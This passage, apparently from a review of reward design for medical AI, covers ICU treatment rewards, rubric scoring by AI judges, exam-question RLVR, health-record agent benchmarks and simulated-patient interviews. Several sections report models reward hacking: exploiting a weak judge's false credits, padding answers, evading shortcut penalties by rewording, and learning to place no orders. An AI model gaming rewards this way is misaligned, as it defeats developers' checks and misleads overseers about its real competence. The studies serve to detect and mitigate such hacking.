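Training adjusts the step rewards so that the patient with the higher score tends to have the higher total reward. Pairs with a larger gap in scores, or with more informative summaries, get more weight. The researchers then trained a fluid and vasopressor policy on this reward, using 25,370 intensive care stays split into training and test sets.

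On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model gave exactly the same score as one of three clinicians 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed exactly 74% of the time. This shows that the model can apply the scale, but the scale already contains the main value judgements. For example, it ranks any survival above any death, even if the surviving patient leaves hospital for a hospice.

The researchers compared the policy with random dosing and with policies trained on three other rewards: survival alone, SOFA and lactate, and NEWS2, a warning score based on vital signs. For each policy, they measured how far doctors' treatment differed from its recommendations and how that difference related to outcomes, after adjusting for age and baseline severity. The table shows the change in outcomes associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in this difference.

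| Reward used in training | Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | Hours until shock resolved | Odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 | × 1.62 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | +5.4 | × 1.65 |
| Survival alone | −0.62 | +5.1 | × 1.65 |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | +6.5 | × 1.36 |
| None (random doses) | +0.21 | −4.2 | × 0.99 |

Agreement with the policy from discharge summaries was associated with the best recovery, and it was associated with survival about as strongly as agreement with the policies from the two survival-based rewards. The pattern was similar in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though weaker for recovery. Tan and colleagues compared outcomes this way because the policies' estimated values use different rewards and so are not comparable, which is also true of Yu and Huang's estimates. Tan and colleagues describe the results as associations, not as evidence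 that the policy would help patients.

The last row of the table is a strong reason for caution. Random dosing uses no medical knowledge, yet patients whose treatment differed more from it recovered from shock 4.2 hours sooner. This is probably because random doses are moderate on average, so the patients whose treatment differed most from them include many who were well enough to need none. Adjusting for baseline severity evidently did not remove this difference. The learned policy favoured minimal treatment for less ill patients, so some of its apparent benefit could have the same cause.

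Combining outcomes is also a problem in the evaluation. The seven-day measure, like the ventilator-free days of Yousuf and colleagues, counts days before a death, so a patient who dies can score as high as a survivor. The study also scores discharge destination from 0 to 7, with 0 for hospice or death, 1 for transfer to another acute hospital, 6 for home with nursing care and 7 for home without it. The regression treats each step as equal, so the difference between going home with and without nursing care counts as much as the difference between dying and being transferred.

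### Inherited habits and admissible rewards

Rewards inferred from people's decisions can reflect their habits. If doctors routinely keep patients on ventilators too long, a method that assumes their decisions are nearly optimal will infer that long ventilation is desirable. Inferring rewards from discharge summaries reduces this problem, since a doctor can report that ordinary treatment had a poor result. But the doctor writing the summary knows how the patient fared and may judge the treatment by that outcome.

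Doctors also weigh outcomes differently, and averaging their preferences can produce a policy that few of them want. In Lee and Liu's simulated ward, 80% of prescribers give resistance a weight of at least 1.8 and the other 20% give it 0.2. The shared policy has no information about which prescriber it is acting for, so in effect it learns from the average weight of 1.54, which no prescriber uses.

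The best reply to the objection about habits is that doctors may have good reasons for their decisions that do not appear in the data. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, argue that if a reward leads to treatment very different from past practice, the designer has more likely forgotten a constraint than discovered a better treatment. They therefore accept a reward only if the estimated value of its best policy is within a set range of the value of the doctors' policy, and the records support that estimate with reasonable confidence. If a proposed reward fails, their algorithm looks for the closest one that passes.

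The reward is a weighted sum, so a policy's value is **w** · **μ**, where **w** holds the weights and **μ** the expected discounted total of each part of the reward. On a simulated HIV treatment task where the true reward was known, the algorithm started from a crude guess and brought two of the three weights close to their true values. But the simulated doctor pursued the true reward with some random errors, and staying close to past behaviour should work best in that situation.

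They also tested the method on decisions about when to take patients off a ventilator, using 6,883 admissions. The reward penalized ventilation lasting more than 48 hours, having to put a patient back on the ventilator (reintubation), and unstable vital signs off the ventilator.

| Penalties in the proposed reward | Effective sample size before adjustment | Effective sample size after adjustment | Adjusted weights (duration, reintubation, instability) |
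|---|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Reintubation only | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| Instability only | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

The adjusted rewards were easier to evaluate in every case, but 13 patients is still far too few to judge a policy. The third adjusted reward also has a small negative weight on the reintubation penalty, so it slightly rewards putting patients back on the ventilator. A reward can therefore meet both conditions without making clinical sense.

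The rewards that passed mostly put a large weight on instability off the ventilator, which favours keeping patients on it longer. Prasad and colleagues point out that this may reveal a bias among doctors, who tend to be cautious about removing the ventilator. The method can therefore expose a habit for people to question, but it cannot show whether the habit is wise. Its restrictions are reasonable for choosing the first policy to test on patients, but they are a poor basis for deciding what medicine should aim for because they favour whatever doctors already do.

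*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) is part of related work that uses past decisions to infer limits on treatment rather than weights. Like the IntelliLung study, it scores ventilation policies partly by how closely they match clinicians' settings, which rewards policies for copying clinicians.

The ventilator system VentPilot also uses intensive care doctors' preferences. Nonalgorithmic points out that hospital records contain only part of the reasoning behind treatment decisions, and these preferences could supply some of the rest. Testing this would require comparing VentPilot with the same system trained without the preferences, as well as running a trial in patients.

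When people disagree about values, researchers don't have to choose one set of weights. Once they have estimated a policy's effect on each outcome separately, they can recalculate its value for any weights without going back to the records. They could then report that A is better for patients whose *w* is below 0.27 and B for the rest, so that each patient can choose based on their own view of disability.

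## Scoring medical answers with rubrics and AI judges

Developers who train language models to answer medical questions also have to combine several goals into one reward. A good reply to a worried parent is accurate, covers what matters, explains when to see a doctor and leaves out what the parent doesn't need. Developers can't check all of this against an answer key, because many differently worded replies would be equally good. They usually use a rubric instead, which is a list of weighted criteria written for that question. A second language model, the judge, checks which criteria the reply meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

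### From criteria to a reward

Let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. Let *g*ₖ be the judge's verdict, 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

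Suppose a user writes that their father has had chest pain for 20 minutes and is sweating. The model replies: "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now, and keep him sitting still while you wait." An invented rubric might score this as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 5 | 1 |
| Tells the user to keep the father at rest | 2 | 1 |
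| Names other warning signs, such as pain spreading to the arm | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −4 | 0 |

The answer earns 5 + 2 points for what it contains and 4 for what it avoids, so the reward is 11/12, or 0.92. Another common formula adds the signed weights of the criteria that are met and divides by the total of the positive weights, which gives 7/8, or 0.88. An empty answer gets 0.33 under the first formula and 0 under the second. Both formulas give GRPO the same training signal, because for any one question each score is a linear function of the other, and GRPO ignores differences in scale and starting point. The signals are no longer the same if the developer also raises negative scores to zero.

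The sign of each weight in a rubric has to match the wording of its criterion. A sample rubric in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) gives "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions" a weight of −2. An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, so a judge that applied the rubric literally would take 2 points from a safe answer. The sample is only an illustration, but the same mistake in training data would teach a model to give unsafe instructions.

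### HealthBench and Rubrics as Rewards

OpenAI published the best-known set of medical rubrics, HealthBench, in 2025 as a test for language models. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians from 26 specialties wrote the scoring criteria. One part, HealthBench Consensus, uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. Another, HealthBench Hard, contains the more difficult conversations.

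In OpenAI's 2025 chart for its gpt-oss models, GPT-4o scored 32.0% on the full test, o3 scored 59.8% and gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%. On the hard part, they scored 0%, 31.6% and 30.0%. All seven models in the chart scored between 82% and 93% on the consensus part. A model could therefore meet most of the criteria that physicians had jointly validated and still miss at least 40% of the points on the full test.

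OpenAI has since released several generations of models, but newer scores are not always comparable with these because OpenAI now penalises long answers on HealthBench. It also uses a successor, HealthBench Professional, which Hicks and colleagues built in 2026 from real conversations with clinicians.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) turned rubrics into training rewards and compared two ways of using them. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results, as above. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives one overall score. The paper's medical data set, RaR-Medicine, pairs each question with a reference answer and a rubric.

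Training needs far more rubrics than physicians can easily write. Many researchers now use RubricHub, a collection of rubrics with criteria written by language models. A model trained on it therefore learns from scores that one AI system assigns using criteria another wrote.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

*Rubrics as Rewards* shares three authors with a study by Mahmoud and colleagues that shows how such training can fail. Mahmoud's team trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions from RubricHub, using groups of 16 answers per question and changing only the judge between them. They repeated the comparison with science questions.

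The judges' errors were measured against a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied rewards. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92.1%. Even the weak judge looks usable by this measure. If the answers really met about a quarter of the criteria, its Youden index would be about 0.6.

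Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the model's answers to 300 test questions. They identified new credits, which are criteria that the training judge had rejected 25 steps earlier but now accepted, and calculated the share of them (by weight) that all three panel models rejected. With the weak medical judge, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. For larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) trained with the weak medical judge, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

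These percentages cover only new credits, so 65% does not mean that 65% of the model's reward was undeserved. Part of the rise may also be due to slower learning. Once real improvements become rare, borderline criteria that flip back and forth make up more of the new credits.

But the panel's own scores confirm that something went wrong. With the weak judge, the average medical reward according to the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. HealthBench scores, which came from a different judge and different rubrics, followed the same course:

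| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Training with the weak judge was still better than no training. By step 450 the model had lost about a fifth of its best gain (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%, but the figure calculated from their scores is 19%). They trained only one model in each setting, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

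The 53,447 wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them, although it had been instructed to require all of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, such as a reason the judge could infer from the context. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

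The panel's verdicts also sometimes differ from those of human experts. The researchers compared all the judges with experts on about 3,200 medical verdicts, using a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and failures. The strong judge scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members (79.7 to 80.9), and the weak judge scored 76.3. This average gap of only about four points led to very different training results, probably because a model in training keeps producing whatever its judge wrongly accepts.

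### A signal for when to stop

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions, have it write ten answers to each question, and calculate how probable those answers are under the same model with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\bigl[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{question, rubric})\bigr]$$

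Both terms are averages per token (a word or part of a word). The gap is normally negative, and as it approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it has the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judges, the training reward did not signal this peak. The benefit of stopping on time was modest, however. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across the three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81. The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it uses answers written with the rubric as the ideal.

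In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the medical rubric. That was about twice the best score of the model trained with the weak judge, which answered without the rubric. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria if it knew what they were. Much of what the model learned in training was probably how to guess criteria it couldn't see, and a long answer that mentions everything is likely to meet many of them.

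### What the rubric leaves out

The errors described so far come from judges misapplying a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a better judge cannot fix. They took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

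| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Facts that belong in an answer are easier to list than the countless ways it could be wrong or padded. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Of all the types of criteria, the model improved most on those for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer. The share of these criteria it met rose from 26% to 60%.

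The HealthBench rubric score did not show this decline. It rose from 21% to 31% for the trained model, while the model's overall rating without rubrics on the same questions fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The HealthBench curves above are therefore good evidence about misapplied rubrics, but not about what rubrics omit.

The size of the decline is uncertain because it depends on the judge and its instructions. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several trained models with the original under two sets of judge instructions. One model beat the original in 20.7% of comparisons when the judge used Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, and in 88.6% when it used the other set. They did not report how a model trained on the ordinary rubric reward performed under the second set.

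Judges can also disagree completely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges without rubrics compared models before and after rubric training. In science, one preferred the original model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. In medicine, both preferred the original model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons. The medical decline has now appeared with several judges, so it is probably real, but doctors did not judge any of these comparisons.

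### Adding up the criteria differently

A weighted sum lets minor points make up for a missing essential one. In the chest pain example, an answer that never mentions an ambulance can still earn 7 of the 12 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as a main cause of the decline and tests the idea by changing only how the criteria are combined.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B and medical rubrics from RubricHub. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria, which were not used in training. One such criterion is whether an urgent referral is clear.

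| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing per group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

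With the weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" in about 10,900 characters, and the answer failed both physician criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral. Limiting the length alone did not help. Grouping the criteria, so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

ProRubric, the method proposed in the paper, also has a language model rewrite each group and add a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer would delay urgent care. It did no better than the much simpler method of having the judge give one overall score. None of the rewards restored appropriateness to its level before training. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what rubrics omit, and these results suggest that how the criteria are added up is a separate part of it.

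### Graded credit

All-or-nothing scoring can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because every answer to a question may get the same reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria for a question into a single group, this happened in about two-thirds of the sets of answers. Graded credit avoids such ties by giving an answer that nearly succeeds a higher reward than one that fails badly.

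Ahmadi and colleagues used graded rewards to train Qwen3-14B on questions about the heart. On 500 heart-related HealthBench examples, accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.502, about the same as the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. A clinician judged 61% of the responses acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. The paper also reports that the F1 score rose from 0.532 to 0.668, but this adds no evidence because every F1 score it gives for these models equals 2*a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the accuracy, as would happen if all the correct labels were positive.

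The comparison was with the original model, which had received neither the graded rewards nor an earlier round of training on example answers, so it measures the effect of the whole procedure rather than of graded credit alone. The last two rows of the ProRubric table are a more direct test, and partial credit made no clear difference there. Graded credit is probably most useful when ties are common.

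### Penalties for padding, and rubrics revised during training

If rubrics reward models for adding material, another remedy is to penalise material that is wrong or unnecessary. FORK, the method of Ryu and colleagues, splits each answer into sentences. Precision *P* is the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary, and recall *C* is the usual weighted share of criteria met. The reward combines them:

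$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2P+C}$$

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall. Because the formula multiplies *P* and *C*, a high score on one cannot make up for a very low score on the other. With β = 1, an answer that meets 90% of the criteria but has only 10% useful sentences scores 0.18, while an answer with 50% on both scores 0.50.

Ryu and colleagues compared FORK with a method in which a language model revises the rubrics during training. At every step, it compares the current model's answers with the original model's and adds criteria for new faults. Ryu and colleagues also tested a reward based on which of two whole answers a judge prefers.

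| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against original model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric revised during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Preference between whole answers | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Revising the rubric helped only slightly, perhaps because the added criteria still went into a weighted sum. FORK did much better, but the judge that picked the winners had instructions to look for accuracy and conciseness, which are close to what FORK rewards.

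FORK also depends more on the rubric in one respect, because a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps meet a criterion. A useful warning that the rubric's writer forgot therefore counts as padding, whereas with an ordinary rubric it would not affect the score.

### Separate rewards for accuracy and reasoning

In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to reward accuracy, faithfulness and completeness separately, without a judge. Their method, Clinical-Objective Relative Policy Optimization (CRPO), trains a small model on multiple-choice medical questions. The model earns 10 points for a right answer, 1 for setting out its reasoning and conclusion in a required format, 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the reasoning, and up to 0.5 for not drifting into other languages or irrelevant text.

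No part of this reward checks whether the reasoning is true or complete, though Gu and colleagues expect the format to encourage both. On the MedQA exam questions, accuracy was 52.4% with CRPO and 50.4% with ordinary GRPO. AI judges counted 9.3 accurate and relevant medical claims per answer with CRPO and 6.9 with GRPO. They also counted 1.06 unsupported claims per answer with CRPO, fewer than the 1.21 with GRPO but more than the 0.69 before training. CRPO's answers tended to be longer than GRPO's, which would raise the count of accurate claims even if the reasoning were no better. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation is still needed.

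The weight of 10 on accuracy also does less to prioritize accuracy than it seems to, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If all five answers to a question are wrong and otherwise score the same, but one refers back to its reasoning, that answer gets an advantage of 2.0. A single right answer among four wrong ones gets the same advantage, although being right adds 10 points and referring back to the reasoning adds only 0.5. On questions the model always gets wrong, it therefore learns to improve how it presents its wrong answers.

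### Audits of rewards and training runs

Developers can test a reward before using it by editing answers and checking how the score changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied this test to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing the answer changed the reward by about 1 point, roughly as much as deleting that advice. Even with ProRubric, the deletion lowered the reward by only 2.2 points. This test needs few resources and would have exposed the problem before any training.

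Auditing a training run in progress is harder because nobody knows when the model began to exploit its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem with a testbed called CHERRL. They add a known bias to the reward, such as a bonus of 0.5 for answers that contain self-praise, and record the score with and without the bonus. They define the start of hacking as the point at which the two scores have clearly separated and the rewarded behavior is common among high-scoring answers.

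Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It did so sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good answers, though only six runs support this pattern. Training on HealthBench raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads the questions, answers and scores from a run and looks for the point where hacking starts. CHERRL lets researchers check such an agent against a known starting point. But real judges have several biases at once, and an agent that can find one planted bias may miss a less obvious one.

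### Expert opinion and patient outcomes

Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that physicians review ChatGPT's health answers, identify failures and help develop the criteria for judging them. Scoring answers against these criteria provides a reward much sooner than waiting for a patient's outcome, and the reward depends directly on what the model wrote. But the score reflects only experts' views of the answer, so the reply in the chest pain example earns the same 0.92 whether the father had a heart attack or a strained muscle, and whether or not anyone called an ambulance.

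Training on rewards from expert-written rubrics cannot correct a mistaken belief that the experts share. Before CAST, the trial of drugs for premature heartbeats, many doctors would probably have given points for recommending encainide or flecainide. A model trained on their rubrics would have learned to recommend these drugs, which the trial found raised the death rate.

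## Clinical tasks with a clear check, and simulated patients

Some medical tasks allow a reward that does not depend on an expert's opinion of each answer. An examination question has an answer key, and a hospital protocol specifies which order to place at which laboratory value. The author of a simulated case knows what is wrong with the patient, and a laboratory test can show whether antibiotics have cleared an infection. Researchers have trained models on all of these. The rewards are much clearer than survival in sepsis, but each check covers only part of what a doctor does for a patient.

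### Examination questions

In *MED-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to apply RLVR to medicine. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. The model had to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its chosen letter between another. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for breaking the format. The training included no examples of medical reasoning.

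They compared it with a copy trained with ordinary supervised learning to produce the correct letter. The two did about equally well on new questions from the same source, but the RLVR model was about 8 percentage points more accurate on 818 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the supervised copy had learned shortcuts that did not work on the other benchmark. But that copy answered without writing out any reasoning, so the gain may come from reasoning before answering rather than from reinforcement learning itself. A copy trained on worked solutions would have been a fairer comparison.

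A multiple-choice answer key is also a weak check on reasoning. With five options, a model that guesses earns the full reward a fifth of the time, whereas a guess at an open-ended mathematics problem is almost never right.

Partway through training, the model began to state its answer at the start of the reasoning section and justify it afterwards. Later it wrote its reasoning before the section's opening marker. By the end it had mostly returned to the required layout, though some answers still used shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise early answers, but the model got around this with other wordings. Neither habit earned a reward for a wrong answer, because the letter still had to match the key, but the reward never depended on whether the reasoning led to the answer.

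Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, penalised both habits by subtracting points when the reasoning resembled stock phrases such as "the correct answer is" and when too many words came before the opening marker. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 questions from each benchmark.

| Model and test | Shortcut rate without penalties | Shortcut rate with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
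|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same exams | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, same exams | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties clearly changed Qwen's behaviour, but on unfamiliar questions Llama took slightly more shortcuts and got fewer answers right. With 200 questions, differences of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance. Tarek and Beheshti also detected shortcuts with the same kinds of phrase matching and word counts that triggered the penalties, so a model that had learned to reword its early answers, as Zhang and colleagues' model did, would have seemed to improve.

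### Orders in a health-record system

MedAgentBench tests whether a model can carry out routine tasks in a hospital's electronic records. In one task, the model looks up a patient's potassium level and orders a replacement dose if it is below 3.5. The protocol requires 10 units for every 0.1 below that threshold, so at a level of 2.8 the correct dose is 70 units. A program can check the order immediately.

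Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, examined whether the benchmark's two versions, with 600 tasks in all, were suitable for training. An agent that did nothing passed 41.7% of the tasks, because many of the patients needed no order. In four types of task, 70% to 97% of cases needed none. When the researchers trained a model on the benchmark with GRPO, within 200 steps it stopped passing any of the tasks that required an order.

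The way GRPO compares attempts probably explains this. If a task requires an order and all four attempts get it wrong, they earn similar rewards and the model learns little. If the task requires no order, any attempt that stops immediately passes, while one that places an order fails. Most of the reward differences the model can learn from therefore favour doing nothing. The model could learn to ignore the records even if the checker graded every final result correctly.

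Mantravadi and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with 508 tasks. Within each task type, they limited the number of cases that needed no order to at most the number that needed one. They also documented hidden formatting rules and fixed a checker that had misclassified 4 of its 30 cases because it used the current date. Doing nothing now passes 8.9% of the tasks. The new reward subtracts 0.20 for finishing without consulting the records and 0.15 for an unnecessary order, and gives partial credit for an order of the right kind. But only 45 of the 508 tasks now call for no order, so the benchmark is a limited test of whether a model overtreats patients.

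In *HealthCraft*, Dent (2026) found a similar problem in a simulated emergency department where failing any safety-critical criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. Some criteria forbid an action, such as ordering a blood thinner for a patient who may have a torn aorta, and an agent that orders nothing meets them automatically. In a small pilot, criteria that rewarded restraint were met 92.9% of the time. Dent concludes that the environment is suitable for evaluation but its reward is not yet safe for training.

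Checking the record system directly avoids some errors that AI judges make. Dent rechecked 44 criteria against the system's log and found 63 disagreements with the judge. In 73% of these, the judge had given credit for actions that did not appear in the log. *PhysicianBench* (2026), another test of agents in health records, describes an agent that wrote an urgent cardiology referral into its plan but never placed the order. The agent also misclassified the patient's hormone deficiency and recommended a drug that was not indicated. A log can reveal the missing referral, but detecting the wrong diagnosis requires a correct answer to compare it with.

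### Tasks the model could not learn by trial and error

Mantravadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the rebuilt benchmark in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its pass rate on 107 test tasks from 16.6% to 18.2%, while supervised training on 354 correct demonstrations raised it to 34.1%. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one type of task, averaging blood sugar readings, which had only six test cases.

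One obstacle was that 3 of the 20 task types require an exact code from a medical catalogue. An order for intravenous magnesium, for example, must carry a particular product number. The reward is correct and prompt, but it is the same for every wrong number, so trying 100 of the thousands of codes gives no hint of the right one. A demonstration supplies the right code immediately.

The other obstacle was that the untrained model never succeeded on 10 of the 20 task types (19 of which appeared in the test set). Mantravadi and colleagues conclude that these 10 types gave no learning signal, which seems too strong. These types account for about half the tasks, yet only 19.5% of the groups in training had identical rewards. Partial credit probably gave many of the failed attempts different rewards, but it did not lead the model to a complete order within 89 training steps.

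The command format also strongly affected scores. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than Qwen, passed 78.7% of the rebuilt benchmark in the original command format, but only about 16% of the training tasks in the format used to train Qwen. A low score may therefore reflect the format more than a model's ability to follow a medical protocol.

The demonstrations came from a conventional program that applied the protocols directly. It passed 354 of the 401 training tasks (88%), a far higher rate than either trained model achieved on the test tasks. If a protocol is precise enough for a program to check every detail of an order, a program can often place the order too. Training a language model is more useful when the check is simple but the task requires interpreting something a conventional program handles badly, such as a doctor's free-text notes.

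Mantravadi and colleagues make claims only about carrying out known protocols. Their checker gives full marks for a dose of 70 units of potassium when the patient's potassium level is 2.8, whether or not that dose helps.

### Interviews with simulated patients

Before a doctor can follow a protocol, someone has to diagnose the patient. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to make diagnoses by interviewing simulated patients. Another copy of the model plays the patient from a script that specifies the illness, the patient's personality and which facts to withhold. In one script, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and says she takes a blood pressure pill. The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks earlier and which caused the swelling, but she names it only if asked which drug it is.

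Training used about 57,000 scripts. Most described ordinary online consultations, 5,000 hid a decisive fact, and 2,583 were adversarial, with patients who might play down an emergency or try to manipulate the doctor. An interview could last up to 60 messages. The agent then submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a level of urgency, a treatment plan and clinical notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the result with access to the script:

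$$R=3\left(\tfrac{2}{9}D+\tfrac{3}{9}M+\tfrac{1}{9}(H+C+N+S)\right)-\text{penalties}$$

*D* is the score for diagnosis and *M* is the score for the treatment plan and urgency. *H*, *C*, *N* and *S* are the scores for history-taking, communication, notes and conversational style. Each score runs from 0 to 1. A perfect diagnosis adds 0.67 points, half as much as perfect scores on *H*, *C*, *N* and *S* combined. In adversarial cases, missing a danger sign subtracts 3 points, enough to cancel the reward for an otherwise perfect interview.

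The script gives the grader a known diagnosis, but much of the reward still depends on an AI judge applying a rubric. Unlike hospital records, a simulator lets the agent repeat the same case, which GRPO requires.

Liévin and colleagues tested the agent on 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new adversarial ones, using the same automated grader as in training. The table also includes AgentClinic, a separate benchmark with cases based on real patients' records.

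| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good list of diagnoses, ordinary cases | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| Good list of diagnoses, adversarial cases | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed an essential question, adversarial cases | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a danger sign, adversarial cases | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Rated the case as less urgent than it was, adversarial cases | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Correct diagnosis, AgentClinic cases from real records | 53.5% | 60.0% |

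A good list includes the correct diagnosis and has at most minor omissions. The improvement from 81.0% to 88.0% is encouraging, but the confidence intervals overlap and the agent had trained on this grader's scores. The gain on AgentClinic was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.079). The clearest change is that the agent asked more of the questions it should have, although it still missed a danger sign in almost a third of the adversarial cases.

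Stronger evidence comes from doctors who compared transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the trained agent in 85 of 97 cases (87.6%). Its biggest advantage was in gathering information, where they preferred it in 90.7% of cases. On the safety of the treatment plan, they preferred it in 42.3% of cases and saw no difference in 54.6%. Most of the rubric studies discussed earlier had no such blinded comparison by doctors.

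The doctors' ratings also exposed a bias in the automated scores. In the 12 cases where the doctors did not prefer the trained agent, it still typically scored 0.31 points higher on a five-point scale when graded with a rubric written for each case. Liévin and colleagues suggest that training against similar graders caused this bias.

### What a simulator can certify

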